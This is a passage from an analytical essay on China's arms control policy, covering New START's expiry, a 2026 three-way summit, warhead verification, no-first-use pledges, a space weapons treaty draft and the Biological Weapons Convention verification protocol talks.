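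New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had not responded to a Russian proposal to keep its limits for another year, according to Gulf Today (2026). On the day the treaty expired, China's foreign ministry said that Chinese forces were on a totally different scale from American and Russian forces, and that China would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. In May, Presidents Xi and Putin jointly criticised Washington for letting the treaty lapse.

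Trump visited Beijing that same month and said afterwards that he had raised nuclear arms control with Xi. He called the conversation just a beginning, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. In October he said talks with Russia and China on "denuclearisation" were under way. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied on 16 October that the American demand for China to take part was unrealistic, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026). She said the United States should first meet its own "special and primary responsibility", according to the Korean service of China Radio International (2026).

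### Who should cut first?

Beijing's case rests largely on the small size of its arsenal. The United States has about six times as many warheads as China, and Russia about seven times as many. If all three froze their arsenals, China would be accepting permanent inferiority. If all three cut by the same percentage, the absolute gap would shrink, but China would have even fewer weapons to survive a first strike. China's embassy in Washington says the country keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, according to BOL News' *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields, says Pentagon*.

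American missile defence strengthens the case. In May 2025 China and Russia condemned the planned "Golden Dome" system, which is meant to shoot down missiles in flight and disable them before launch, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*. No foreseeable system could stop a thousand warheads, but one that could stop 50 would matter a great deal to a country that expected to have 60 left.

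Washington can reply that cuts by the largest powers have not led to Chinese restraint. The American and Russian stockpiles are far smaller than in the 1980s, and New START still capped their deployed warheads while China's arsenal grew from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024. The United States also has to deter Russia and China together, so cutting deeply while China was free to build would be risky. The gap in missiles is already smaller than the gap in warheads, and SIPRI says that by about 2030 China could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as either Russia or the United States.

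After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said China could catch up with American nuclear capabilities within a decade, according to Qatar Day's *Trump Says China Expanding Nuclear Arsenal at Rapid Pace* (2026). Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence for this. Even 1,500 warheads by 2035, the highest of the Pentagon's projections, would be less than half the current American stockpile.

Hui Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, disputes that China is racing for parity. Using Chinese sources, he argues that since the 1960s China's leaders have sized the force according to who they thought the main adversary was. On this account, they built up against the Soviet Union and are now doing the same against the United States. That motive is less alarming than a wish for superiority, but it offers little comfort to an American negotiator. If the "minimum" depends on the adversary, China could keep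 raising it for as long as American forces improve.

Both governments have a point, but their positions are also convenient for them. China asks for cuts that it knows no American president is likely to make, and the United States calls for three-way limits just after letting the only existing limits lapse.

### What the leaders promised in Shenzhen

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first three-way meeting of the countries' leaders. The last of their declaration's four points repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. It also promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The declaration sets no limits or timetable and has no provision for verification. Putin said that it set no ambitious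 goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

This is still a change for China, which had refused to discuss its nuclear forces in a three-way format. It had previously discussed nuclear risks with the other four recognised nuclear powers, but that group included Britain and France, whose arsenals are smaller than China's. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's statement before the meeting also left out China's usual condition that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts first. He may have left it out simply to be polite as host, since his foreign ministry had repeated the condition a month earlier.

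Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked China to stop building, the Chinese asked whether he would cut 2,000 weapons. If he reported this accurately, the condition is more specific than Beijing's official "when conditions are ripe". A cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times as many as China has. Trump called reductions on that scale "a hard thing" for him to do.

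Little has followed. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the three countries would keep in touch at working level. On 25 November, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would continue the work, but that no three-way consultations were scheduled, according to Life.ru (2026), another Russian news site.

The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with an agreement to announce missile launches beforehand. Russia already has such agreements with both China and the United States, and China has voluntarily notified Washington of individual tests. China could also open a crisis centre staffed around the clock, as the United States and Russia have. Xi called in Shenzhen for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, though the declaration creates none. Neither a launch agreement nor a crisis centre would require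 China to admit inspectors or reveal how many warheads it has.

A more ambitious suggestion is that all three countries observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks that China would be unlikely to exceed it even if it loaded every launcher it has. If he is right, the limit would constrain the United States and Russia but not, for now, China, so Beijing's complaint about unequal arsenals would not be a reason to refuse it. China would need another reason, such as wanting to keep its future options open or to avoid the counting that would come with a formal limit. The think tank warns that the arrangement could become unstable without verification.

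### Can experts prepare the inspections first?

If China agreed to reduce its warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that the objects it dismantles are real warheads. They could measure the objects' radiation, but a detailed measurement also reveals how much plutonium a warhead contains and some details of its design. Engineers have therefore worked on *information barriers*, electronics that take the full measurement, compare it with the measurement expected from a warhead and show the inspector only a yes or a no. Inspectors also need seals and cameras to ensure that nobody swaps the object before it is dismantled. None of this requires a country to disclose where its other warheads are.

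Chinese experts took part in both of the groups of government experts that the United Nations set up on verifying nuclear disarmament, which reported in 2019 and 2023. *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that these experts helped both groups agree on their reports and that China has done its own research on verification methods and procedures. The ministry submitted these views when the UN asked governments about a proposed permanent group of scientific and technical experts.

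China supports such a group on the condition that it works by consensus, under the Conference on Disarmament, and starts with the easier tasks. China also says that verification must be tied to a specific treaty, that the group must not produce standard models for future treaties, even "in disguised form", and that talk about verification can't replace disarmament.

Some of this is reasonable. A method for counting warheads on missiles would be of little use for a treaty on stored warheads, so there may be no good universal template. But the consensus rule would let any member stop the work, and the Conference has not produced a treaty since the test ban talks of the 1990s. Tying verification to specific treaties is also a problem because no treaty on warhead numbers is under negotiation, and governments will hesitate to start negotiating one until they know that inspectors could check it.

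Scientists had designed and tested the seismic part of the test ban's monitoring network before treaty negotiations opened in 1994. The disarmament body in Geneva set up a group of seismologists in 1976, and they spent almost two decades working out how countries could share recordings of earthquakes and explosions. China's conditions would allow scientists to do similar research on warheads, but would make it hard for them to agree on a finished design before governments had agreed on a treaty.

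## Does China prefer pledges to limits that can be checked?

China's conditions for the UN expert group fit a common complaint about its arms control policy, that Beijing offers promises when others ask for numbers and inspectors. Gallagher sees the same contrast, though she is more sympathetic to Beijing than most who make the complaint. She writes that during the Cold War, Washington regarded promises about behaviour as "arms control junk food" because a government can change its behaviour much faster than its weapons.

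A *declaratory pledge* is a promise with no means of checking whether it is kept. China has made or proposed several, but it has also refused some that other countries wanted it to make.

### No first use

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. It also promised never to use or threaten to use them against states that had none. It has not withdrawn either promise, and it is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers with a general policy of no first use.

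In 1994 China sent the other four nuclear-weapon states a draft treaty that would have made its no-first-use pledge mutual. That September, China and Russia agreed not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim their missiles at each other. In June 1998 China and the United States also agreed not to aim their missiles at each other, but the United States made no promise about first use. Outsiders can't check whether any of these pledges are being kept. A missile's target is data in its guidance system, which crews can change quickly and satellites can't see.

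China revived the treaty idea in July 2024, in a paper for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024) proposes that the five powers promise, in a treaty or a political statement, not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. The treaty would have unlimited duration and allow no reservations, but any member could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its "supreme interests", with no notice period specified. The proposed elements include nothing on inspections, the number of weapons or how ready they are to fire.

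American officials were at first willing to talk. *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, in Arms Control Today, reports that Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said in the spring of 2024 that she would love to ask Chinese officials how they could declare no first use when everything they were developing seemed inconsistent with it. By August, American officials were more critical. China had suspended its arms control consultations with Washington the month it submitted the paper, and a State Department official told The Washington Times (2024) that the proposal looked like an attempt to deflect blame for refusing serious talks. The official said American diplomats in Geneva had asked Chinese officials about joining arms talks and received no response.

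Russia responded more politely. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, found "grains of reason" in the proposal and said that further steps depended on the West. Nikolai Sokov, a Russian arms control specialist, expects Moscow to avoid openly rejecting the treaty, because it needs China's support, and to shift the blame to the Western powers. He adds that this could become awkward if Washington backed the idea. His assessment appears alongside those of an American and a Chinese specialist in *Evaluating Current Arms Control Proposals* (2024), published by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank.

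China repeated the call in April 2026, in its paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, made it again at the United Nations on 16 October, Xinhua reported.

### What is the pledge worth?

A pledge is easy to make, so the best defence of China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first rests on how it handled those weapons. For decades it kept its missile warheads in central stores at each base. Before a strike, it would have had to send them to the launch units to be fitted to the missiles. Mount (2024), in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, calls this a costly signal, because stored warheads are easier to destroy in a surprise attack. China accepted that risk to maintain a practice consistent with its pledge. The Soviet Union also declared no first use, in 1982, but by Gallagher's account it did not change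 its plans and training to match.

Separate storage was never a perfect signal, because a government planning a surprise attack could quietly fit the warheads beforehand. It therefore hampers retaliation more than it hampers a first strike. But a government that decided to fire in the middle of a crisis would need time to prepare, and its enemies might see the preparations.

That evidence is weakening as China's forces change. In a second paper, Mount (2024) reports that the United States expects large numbers of the new silo-based and submarine-based weapons to be ready to launch on warning of an attack. Launching on warning does not break the pledge, because the other side would have fired first. But missiles that can launch within minutes of a warning can launch just as fast without one, so only China's intentions would distinguish its forces from those of a country that had made no pledge.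 The Pentagon already doubts those intentions. According to The Washington Times, the Pentagon wrote in its annual report that China's strategy probably allows for nuclear retaliation for a non-nuclear attack that threatens its nuclear forces, and that China would use nuclear weapons if defeat over Taiwan endangered Communist Party rule.

China's secrecy also weakens the defence, because outsiders can judge the pledge by how China handles its warheads only if they can observe this. Kristensen and colleagues still think that nearly all Chinese warheads are kept apart from their missiles, but they have to infer it.

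Amy Woolf, the American contributor to the IISS study, argues against the proposed no-first-use treaty. By Washington's usual standard, a verification system should reveal a violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any military benefit. With a bare promise, the first sign of a violation could be a nuclear explosion. She adds that a promise everyone believed might make conventional war more likely, since fear of nuclear use makes governments cautious. Alberque (2025) also thinks that wider adoption of no first use could raise the risk of war. These two objections are in tension, because the pledge could embolden an aggressor only to the extent that it was credible.

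IISS presents a reply from Dai Huaicheng, who heads the secretariat of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. He argues that a mutual pledge could reduce the role of nuclear weapons in each country's defence, and might lead Russia and the United States to consider giving up launch on warning. In his view, the pledge would come first and changes to forces would follow, whereas Woolf wants those changes in the treaty itself.

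Part of the promise could in principle be checked. The five powers could agree to store warheads away from missiles, and inspectors could visit launch units to confirm that no missile was armed. Woolf expects China to reject such inspections, but expects the others to hesitate too, because they would have to give up prompt launch. The United States might have more to lose, because its missile submarines go to sea with warheads fitted.

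Chinese officials can also point out that verified treaties don't last forever. *Who is undermining guardrails of nuclear arms control?*, a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, lists the American withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies Treaty. This is a fair answer to the complaint that pledges are reversible. But a state that leaves a treaty on missile numbers normally has to announce it and then build and deploy the missiles, whereas a government can drop a no-first-use policy in a private meeting.

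In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) explains why the two governments assess the pledge differently. Mainstream Chinese analysts judge a nuclear strategy by whether it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. The United States keeps the option of first use in extreme circumstances, so it fails the first test. American strategists tend to assume that any nuclear power losing a conventional war would threaten to escalate, whatever it had promised.

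### A space treaty with verification left for later

The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not other kinds of weapons. In 1985 the Conference on Disarmament set up a committee to study an arms race in space, and the United States opposed giving it a mandate to negotiate, according to NTI's *PAROS Treaty*. In February 2008 China and Russia submitted a draft treaty that would have banned placing any weapon in space and using or threatening force against other countries' satellites.

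The draft treaty said only that verification "may be the subject of an additional protocol", according to the Stimson Center's *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons*. Outsiders can track objects in orbit, but they have a much harder time telling from the ground what a satellite is for. A satellite built to approach and repair others could also damage them. Inspecting payloads before launch would tell outsiders more, but the launching state would have to let foreigners see its satellites.

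The United States sent a detailed reply that August, circulated as the Conference on Disarmament's *Analysis of a Draft Treaty on Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (2008). China and Russia published a new version in June 2014, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Treaty on the Prevention of Placement of Weapons in Outer Space* (2014). Comparing the two documents shows which American objections China and Russia met.

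| American objection in 2008 | Chinese and Russian text of 2014 |
|---|---|
| A simple majority could amend the treaty and bind everyone | Amendments need consensus |
| An executive body could take undefined "steps to put an end to the violation" | The body may hold consultations, convene members to rule on a violation, and refer disputes to the United Nations |
| No binding verification system | Members "recognize the need" for verification, which may be the subject of a later protocol |
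| No limits on developing, testing or deploying anti-satellite weapons on the ground | Still none, though members may not attack one another's satellites |

China and Russia made concessions on who would control the treaty but barely changed their positions on verification or ground-based weapons. The omission of ground-based weapons was particularly awkward for Beijing, because China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a ground-launched missile in January 2007, and the United States read the draft as allowing it to do so again.

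American officials called the new version "fundamentally flawed" in 2014, according to SpaceNews, and "hollow and hypocritical" in 2018, according to AFP's *US dismisses 'hypocritical' draft space weapons treaty* (2018). Beijing mostly responded by inviting others to help revise the text. In 2014 its ambassador, Wu Haitao, said China was open to suggestions for improving it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and China table new draft treaty to prevent weapons in space*. In 2018 the Chinese and Russian envoys urged Washington to work with them on a text everyone could accept.

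The United States would not have accepted China's space treaty even with a better verification clause. Its 2008 paper also says that a ban on weapons in space cannot be effectively verified, and that new limits on space systems are not in the American national interest. The paper supports voluntary confidence-building measures, as long as they are not linked to an arms control agreement, whereas China wanted a binding treaty without checks.

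In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Others can check this promise from outside, because such a test scatters debris that radars can follow. That December, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment, and China voted against it.

### Warning before a launch

A missile test can look like the start of an attack, so some countries tell each other about launches in advance. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of a strategic missile launch, including the launch and impact areas. China signed a launch notification agreement with Russia in October 2009 and extended it in 2020. It has no such agreement with the United States, which got only voluntary notice of the Chinese tests in September 2024 and July 2026.

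This promise is the easiest to check because warning satellites detect the heat of a rising missile. A country with these satellites can compare each notice with what happened and see any launch it was not told about. Nobody needs access to a base, and the notice does not reveal how many missiles or warheads the sender has.

In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, asked for more than voluntary notice, suggesting a common arrangement for all five recognised nuclear powers. The following year, China still had not responded to American ideas for reducing nuclear risks, according to Arms Control Today's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. China has also stayed out of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 agreement that has no inspections and whose members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets.

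China already gives Russia such notices, so fear of exposure cannot explain much of this. A more likely reason is that a standing agreement would oblige China to keep informing Washington during a quarrel over Taiwan, whereas it can stop voluntary notices whenever it wants to show displeasure. Treating the two countries differently would also fit Gallagher's point about settling the relationship first, which Beijing has largely done with Moscow.

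### Fixed preference or bargaining position?

China's record does not fit a simple preference for pledges over limits that can be checked. It did not welcome the Hague code or the ban on destructive anti-satellite tests, though both are pledges. It has accepted binding chemical weapons inspections and agreed to numerical limits on troops near some of its borders, and it reports its arms transfers to a UN register.

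The United States has not always insisted on verification. In 2001 it rejected a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In May 2006 it proposed a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons with no international verification, leaving each state to monitor the others by its own means. China supports negotiating such a ban under a 1995 mandate that calls for effective international verification, but those negotiations have never begun in earnest.

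The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (April 2026), written for the review conference, repeats two positions from the 2025 white paper, that the countries with the largest arsenals should make verifiable cuts and that transparency should stay voluntary. Beijing evidently understands the value of numbers that others can check, and wants them for American and Russian weapons before its own.

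Self-interest explains much of the pattern. The space draft would stop the United States from putting missile defence interceptors in orbit but leave China's ground-based anti-satellite missiles in place. A mutual no-first-use treaty would take away a threat that Washington uses to protect its allies, as China's conventional forces grow stronger.

That explanation does not fit the 1964 pledge so well. China promised not to use nuclear weapons first at a time when its conventional forces were poorly equipped and it had carried out a single successful nuclear test. Countries that feel conventionally weak usually keep the option of first use, as the United States did when it feared Soviet armies in Europe. Russia dropped the Soviet pledge in 1993 for the same reason. China kept its promise through decades of weakness and stored its warheads accordingly, so its leaders probably believed in it.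 This record is weaker evidence about China's current leaders, who are building a larger and readier force.

China therefore does seem to prefer pledges for its own nuclear weapons, on which it has accepted no numerical limit, but this doesn't describe its arms control policy as a whole. Elsewhere its position depends on whom a rule would constrain and on its relations with the other party. A launch notification agreement with Washington would test this without requiring China to reveal anything it doesn't already tell Moscow. If China signed during a calmer period, that would suggest that its earlier refusal was about relations with the United States. If it still refused, it would seem less likely that better relations would lead it to accept limits on warheads.

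## What has China wanted from a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention?

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and has long said it wants a legally binding system to verify compliance, which the convention has never had. Between 1995 and 2001 governments came close to agreeing on a protocol that would have created one, and China's delegates spent much of that time trying to limit which sites inspectors could enter and who could send them. The United States then rejected the draft, so China never had to decide whether to accept it.

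### Why biological weapons are hard to verify

The convention prohibits biological agents and toxins unless a state holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), from a series of daily reports on the convention's meetings in Geneva, calls this the "general purpose criterion". Because the ban isn't limited to particular microbes or machines, it stays up to date as science changes, but this also makes an inspector's job harder. Finding anthrax in a laboratory does not by itself prove a violation, because vaccine researchers need anthrax too.

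Counting doesn't help much either. Suppose a bacterial culture doubles its mass every hour. One gram would become about a kilogram in ten hours and about a tonne in twenty, if the plant could feed and hold it all. A government could therefore keep a few vials instead of a stockpile and grow what it needed shortly before use. Workers could then sterilise the tanks with steam, as drug makers do between batches.

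Inspections can also harm an innocent host. A company may have spent years developing the strain that makes its drug, and a sample would give a competitor much of what it needs to copy the product.

### Declarations, visits and investigations

According to the Acronym Institute, governments decided to strengthen the convention partly because they had learned that some members were running secret weapons programmes. Experts studied possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, a special conference approved negotiations in 1994, and substantive talks began in January 1995. China was already cooperating with India and Iran, and the three submitted a joint paper to the 1994 conference.

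The negotiators worked on a "rolling text", with square brackets around any wording that a delegation disputed. By spring 2001 it had about 1,400 brackets. On 30 March the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered his own 210-page compromise text. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen 2001) describes how the delegations received it.

Under both drafts, states would *declare* their most relevant facilities, such as biological defence laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would *visit* some of these at random, and could also visit to clear up doubts about a declaration. A state that suspected a violation could request an *investigation* of a facility or of an area where someone seemed to have used a biological weapon. Supporters wanted the system to make a government that was considering cheating unsure whether it would be caught, though they did not expect it to catch every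 hidden programme.

### What China wanted changed

| Issue | China's position | Tóth's text of March 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Past weapons programmes | Declare them back to June 1925, to include Japan's wartime programme | A summary covering 1946 until the state joined the convention |
| Suspicious sites that a state has not declared | Consultation between the governments | Consultation or a longer procedure, as the suspected state chooses; the longer one can end in a compulsory visit |
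| Starting an investigation | Objected to Tóth's voting rules | An approval vote for facilities; automatic after an alleged attack unless three quarters vote to stop it |
| Export controls | One system for all members; abolish separate groups of exporters | National controls stay; members report on them and may consult one another |
| Entry into force | Britain, Russia and the United States must all ratify | Any 65 states, with a minimum from each region |

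The parties also disagreed about which ordinary production plants a state should have to declare. Wilson (1999), in *Strengthening the BWC*, puts China and the Western countries at opposite extremes. China reportedly wanted the rule to cover only plants that operated at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of protection against leaks. This would have been a clear criterion, and China seems to have reasoned that a government would probably put a secret programme in such a plant. Western delegates replied that past weapons programmes had operated without any formal containment.

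They also pointed out that most level 3 facilities were in the West, so Western countries would have to submit most of the declarations. China apparently thought this appropriate, since the West had most of the resources and was therefore the most likely source of illicit weapons. In July 1998 China had also submitted a nine-page paper, *Declaration formats*, on what states should declare about their biological defence programmes. The United States had the largest such programme and wanted to limit what it declared about it.

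Undeclared sites caused the sharpest dispute over access. China set out its approach in a January 1999 paper, *Clarification procedures and voluntary visit*. China, Iran and other non-aligned countries held that governments should settle doubts about an undeclared facility by consulting each other. The European Union wanted inspectors to be able to insist on a visit. Tóth tried to satisfy both sides with a compromise procedure.

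1. A state asks another about a facility that it thinks the other should have declared. The suspected state chooses between ordinary consultation and the longer clarification procedure.
2. If it chooses the longer procedure, it has 30 days to answer in writing. The two sides then meet if the answer has not settled the matter.
3. The head of the protocol's organisation may suggest that the suspected state offer a visit. It has 21 days to do so.
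4. If it makes no offer, the matter goes to an Executive Council, on which the suspected state can take part in the decision. The Council can order a visit by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote.

The two deadlines alone give a suspected state 51 days before the Council takes up the case, more than enough time to clean out a fermenter. The state could also avoid the whole procedure by choosing consultation at the start. China still called Tóth's treatment of this and other issues "one-sided".

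Opponents of compulsory visits reasonably argued that a government with serious suspicions could ask for an investigation. But China disliked the rules for investigations too. Wilson reports that China, India, Iran and Pakistan were particularly worried that inspectors studying an outbreak would follow the evidence into a laboratory. Delegates were thinking of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, near a military biological facility that other governments suspected of making weapons.

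China's positions would have reinforced one another. A plant with little containment would not have had to be declared, even if it hid a weapons programme. Inspectors could have visited it only with the host's consent, or after another government had made a formal accusation and the Council had let an investigation go ahead. A suspicious government might well have decided that an accusation wasn't worth the diplomatic damage.

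But China was not the only country trying to limit inspections. The United States considered even Britain's mild proposal for random visits too strong, and wanted to limit declarations about biological defence. Wilson writes that Washington wanted the Western countries to look united because it feared people would notice how close many of its positions were to those of China and India.

### The price of a deal

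China cared at least as much about trade as about inspections. Its main target was the Australia Group, an informal arrangement formed in the mid-1980s after Western and Asian companies helped Iraq acquire chemical weapons. Its members, about thirty in 1999, coordinate export controls on equipment and materials that could be used for chemical or biological weapons, and tell each other which sales they have refused. China was not a member and thought the group discriminated against developing countries.

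In the spring of 2001 China proposed replacement export rules within the protocol. Members would trade freely with one another, using a common control list and certificates stating who would use the goods. They would generally not sell to states outside the protocol. They would have to report each refusal to sell and could challenge one another's refusals. China's ambassador, Hu Xiaodi, said that timely conclusion of the protocol depended on whether it "properly addressed" transfers and export controls. He argued that once it took effect, members should amend or abolish any export controls incompatible with it.

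Western governments refused. Italy asked whether any country proposing a dispute system would really let an international body overturn its own decision to block a dangerous sale. China and its allies could point out that the Australia Group's members had promised during the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations to review the group's work, but outsiders had seen no change in the two and a half years since the convention took effect.

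Inspections and access to technology had little technical connection, but many delegations offered to accept stronger inspections in return for easier access. This makes it hard to know how firm China's objections to inspections were. China may have been willing to drop some of them for concessions on exports, as it dropped its demand to allow peaceful nuclear explosions in the test ban talks.

China seemed in no hurry to conclude the negotiations. On 4 May 2001 it joined Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka in calling for an immediate return to the rolling text, although the negotiating group had fewer than 30 working days left. About forty countries preferred Tóth's version. China then tried to have the session's report describe the rolling text as the "only basis for negotiations", but settled for "underlying basis".

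### The American rejection

*The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part supported Tóth's text by the time the last session opened on 23 July 2001. Two days later the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept it. According to USINFO (2001), a US government news service, he said the proposed mechanisms "would not achieve their objectives" and that no modification could change this. The United States argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheats and would expose American biological defence work and company secrets to foreigners.

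The first part of this argument had some force, because a biological programme is easy to hide and Tóth had accepted many delays. But the United States had worked to weaken the system that it then called too weak. It also rejected both the draft and further efforts to negotiate a protocol, so nobody could try to repair the draft.

*BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* (Rissanen 2001) reports that the other countries decided not to finish the protocol without the United States. According to the Acronym Institute, China did not comment on the US rejection until 17 August, the session's final day, when it said that "the position of one country" had made substantive negotiations impossible. The session ended without an agreed report.

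Because the United States pulled out, China never had to decide whether to sign the protocol. Ward (2004) thinks the talks would have reached an impasse anyway over the export control demands of China and the non-aligned countries. He may be right, since Tóth reported in May that positions on the subject were still "very far apart". But China had made late concessions in the test ban talks, and it would have been uncomfortable being one of a handful of countries blocking a popular treaty.

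### Accusations in both directions

Since then Beijing has presented itself as the protocol's defender. The Foreign Ministry says China took an active part in the negotiations and regretted their failure. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the ministry's head of arms control, included "Blocking negotiation of BWC verification protocol" in a list of American failings he posted on Twitter. The charge was substantially fair, since Washington had ended the negotiations and had not supported new ones, though VOA's *Fact, Fiction in China’s Critique of U.S. Arms Control* rated it misleading.

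The US government doubts China's compliance with the convention. VOA reports that the State Department's 2020 compliance report repeated an earlier finding that China had an offensive biological weapons programme before it joined in 1984, and said that China had not documented the programme's elimination. China has always denied having one. The protocol would have required China to describe any offensive programme between 1946 and 1984 or formally declare that there was none. This would not have settled the dispute, but it would have produced a document to check. China's proposal to start the period in 1925 would have lengthened it, so the proposal was not a way to avoid the question.

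Since 2020 Chinese officials have also called for an investigation of Fort Detrick, the US army's biological defence centre in Maryland, and in 2022 they repeated Russia's claim that Washington was funding military biological work in Ukraine. The United States says it was helping public health laboratories there to detect diseases and store dangerous microbes safely.

Without a protocol, a member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, as Russia did over Ukraine in the autumn of 2022, when it asked the Council to set up a commission of investigation. China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other members abstained. So China is willing to support a compulsory investigation of laboratories linked to a rival, though it could veto a similar investigation of its own laboratories.

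### A new working group and an American surprise

In December 2022 the convention's members created a working group to strengthen it, with verification as one of the group's seven topics. They agreed that the group would not replace the 1994 negotiating mandate, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Governments could therefore, in theory, resume the old talks.

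President Trump surprised many people on 23 September 2025 by telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the convention's members to use the political opening and worry less about the details.

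The proposal contained few details. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological disarmament, notes that the president spent less than two minutes on the subject and that no policy paper followed. In December Thomas DiNanno, who two months later accused China of secret nuclear tests, explained the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested using AI to help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures" but did not explain how, and when he returned to verification in his last paragraph, he did not connect it to AI.

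The closest thing to a Chinese reply came in October 2025, when the disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called a verification mechanism "the most effective means" of ensuring compliance and welcomed concrete proposals from all sides (Shen 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*). He did not mention Trump or an AI system for the convention.

Beijing had clear reasons not to embrace the idea. Trump had introduced it by blaming the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", a clear reference to the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory. The kind of system that DiNanno described would also find suspicious patterns in research papers, trade records and genetic data, so whoever chose the data and trained the software would have great influence over which countries looked guilty. China objected to the use of American intelligence in the test ban talks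 for much the same reason.

The working group missed its target of finishing in 2025, and by the end of its August 2026 session its members had agreed on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, including nearly all the text on what future verification talks should cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the conference that created the group, warned that the process "risks imploding" if the last session, planned for 7 to 11 December, failed.

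China has not been the main obstacle to a protocol. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions, and reports that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". The United States also wanted to limit verification to the convention's basic bans on making and keeping biological weapons, while many other countries wanted it to apply more widely. China did insist in August that the report at least "acknowledge" the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that it has promoted since 2021 and that the United States wanted to leave out.

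Under the draft report, a conference in 2027 would set up another working group to discuss verification measures, including "possible" legally binding ones. Success in December would therefore not produce any inspections, and China can support the plan without saying whether inspectors should be able to enter a laboratory it has not declared.

### Wuhan as a test

The best practical test of China's attitude to biological inspections was the World Health Organization (WHO) study of how COVID-19 began. In early 2021 an international team convened by the WHO spent four weeks in Wuhan, half of them in quarantine, for the study, which it conducted jointly with Chinese scientists on terms China had agreed to in advance. The team spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses, and the joint report described a laboratory accident as an "extremely unlikely" origin.

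Some team members later said they had received summaries of the earliest known cases but not the patient records behind them. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had struggled to get raw data. That July WHO proposed a second phase, including audits of laboratories in the area. China refused, and the next month its ambassador in Geneva asked WHO to investigate Fort Detrick. In June 2025 WHO's expert advisers said China had still not provided much of the information they requested, including details of the work and safety conditions at the Wuhan laboratories. They could neither confirm nor rule out an accident there.

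This episode is close to what China feared in 1999, that inspectors studying an outbreak might go on to enter a laboratory. China accepted a visit whose terms it had helped write and refused one that others had designed, which fits its preference for voluntary visits.

It is still an imperfect test. WHO had no legal right to enter, so China broke no inspection treaty by refusing. WHO was also investigating where a disease came from, not whether anyone was making weapons. A laboratory accident during peaceful research would not violate the convention, and China could have argued that a protocol's inspectors had no right to look for one. Politicians abroad were also already demanding compensation from China, and many governments in that position would have been reluctant to hand over evidence against themselves.

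The protocol might not have opened the laboratories much further either. Under Tóth's text, a host would have decided how much access to give during a random visit, and the inspectors might not have been allowed to report what it refused to show them. A visit of a few hours to the institute, with the hosts deciding what to disclose, would have been well within those rules. Only an investigation could have gone further, and that would have required another government to first accuse China of violating the convention.

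### What does China's support cost?

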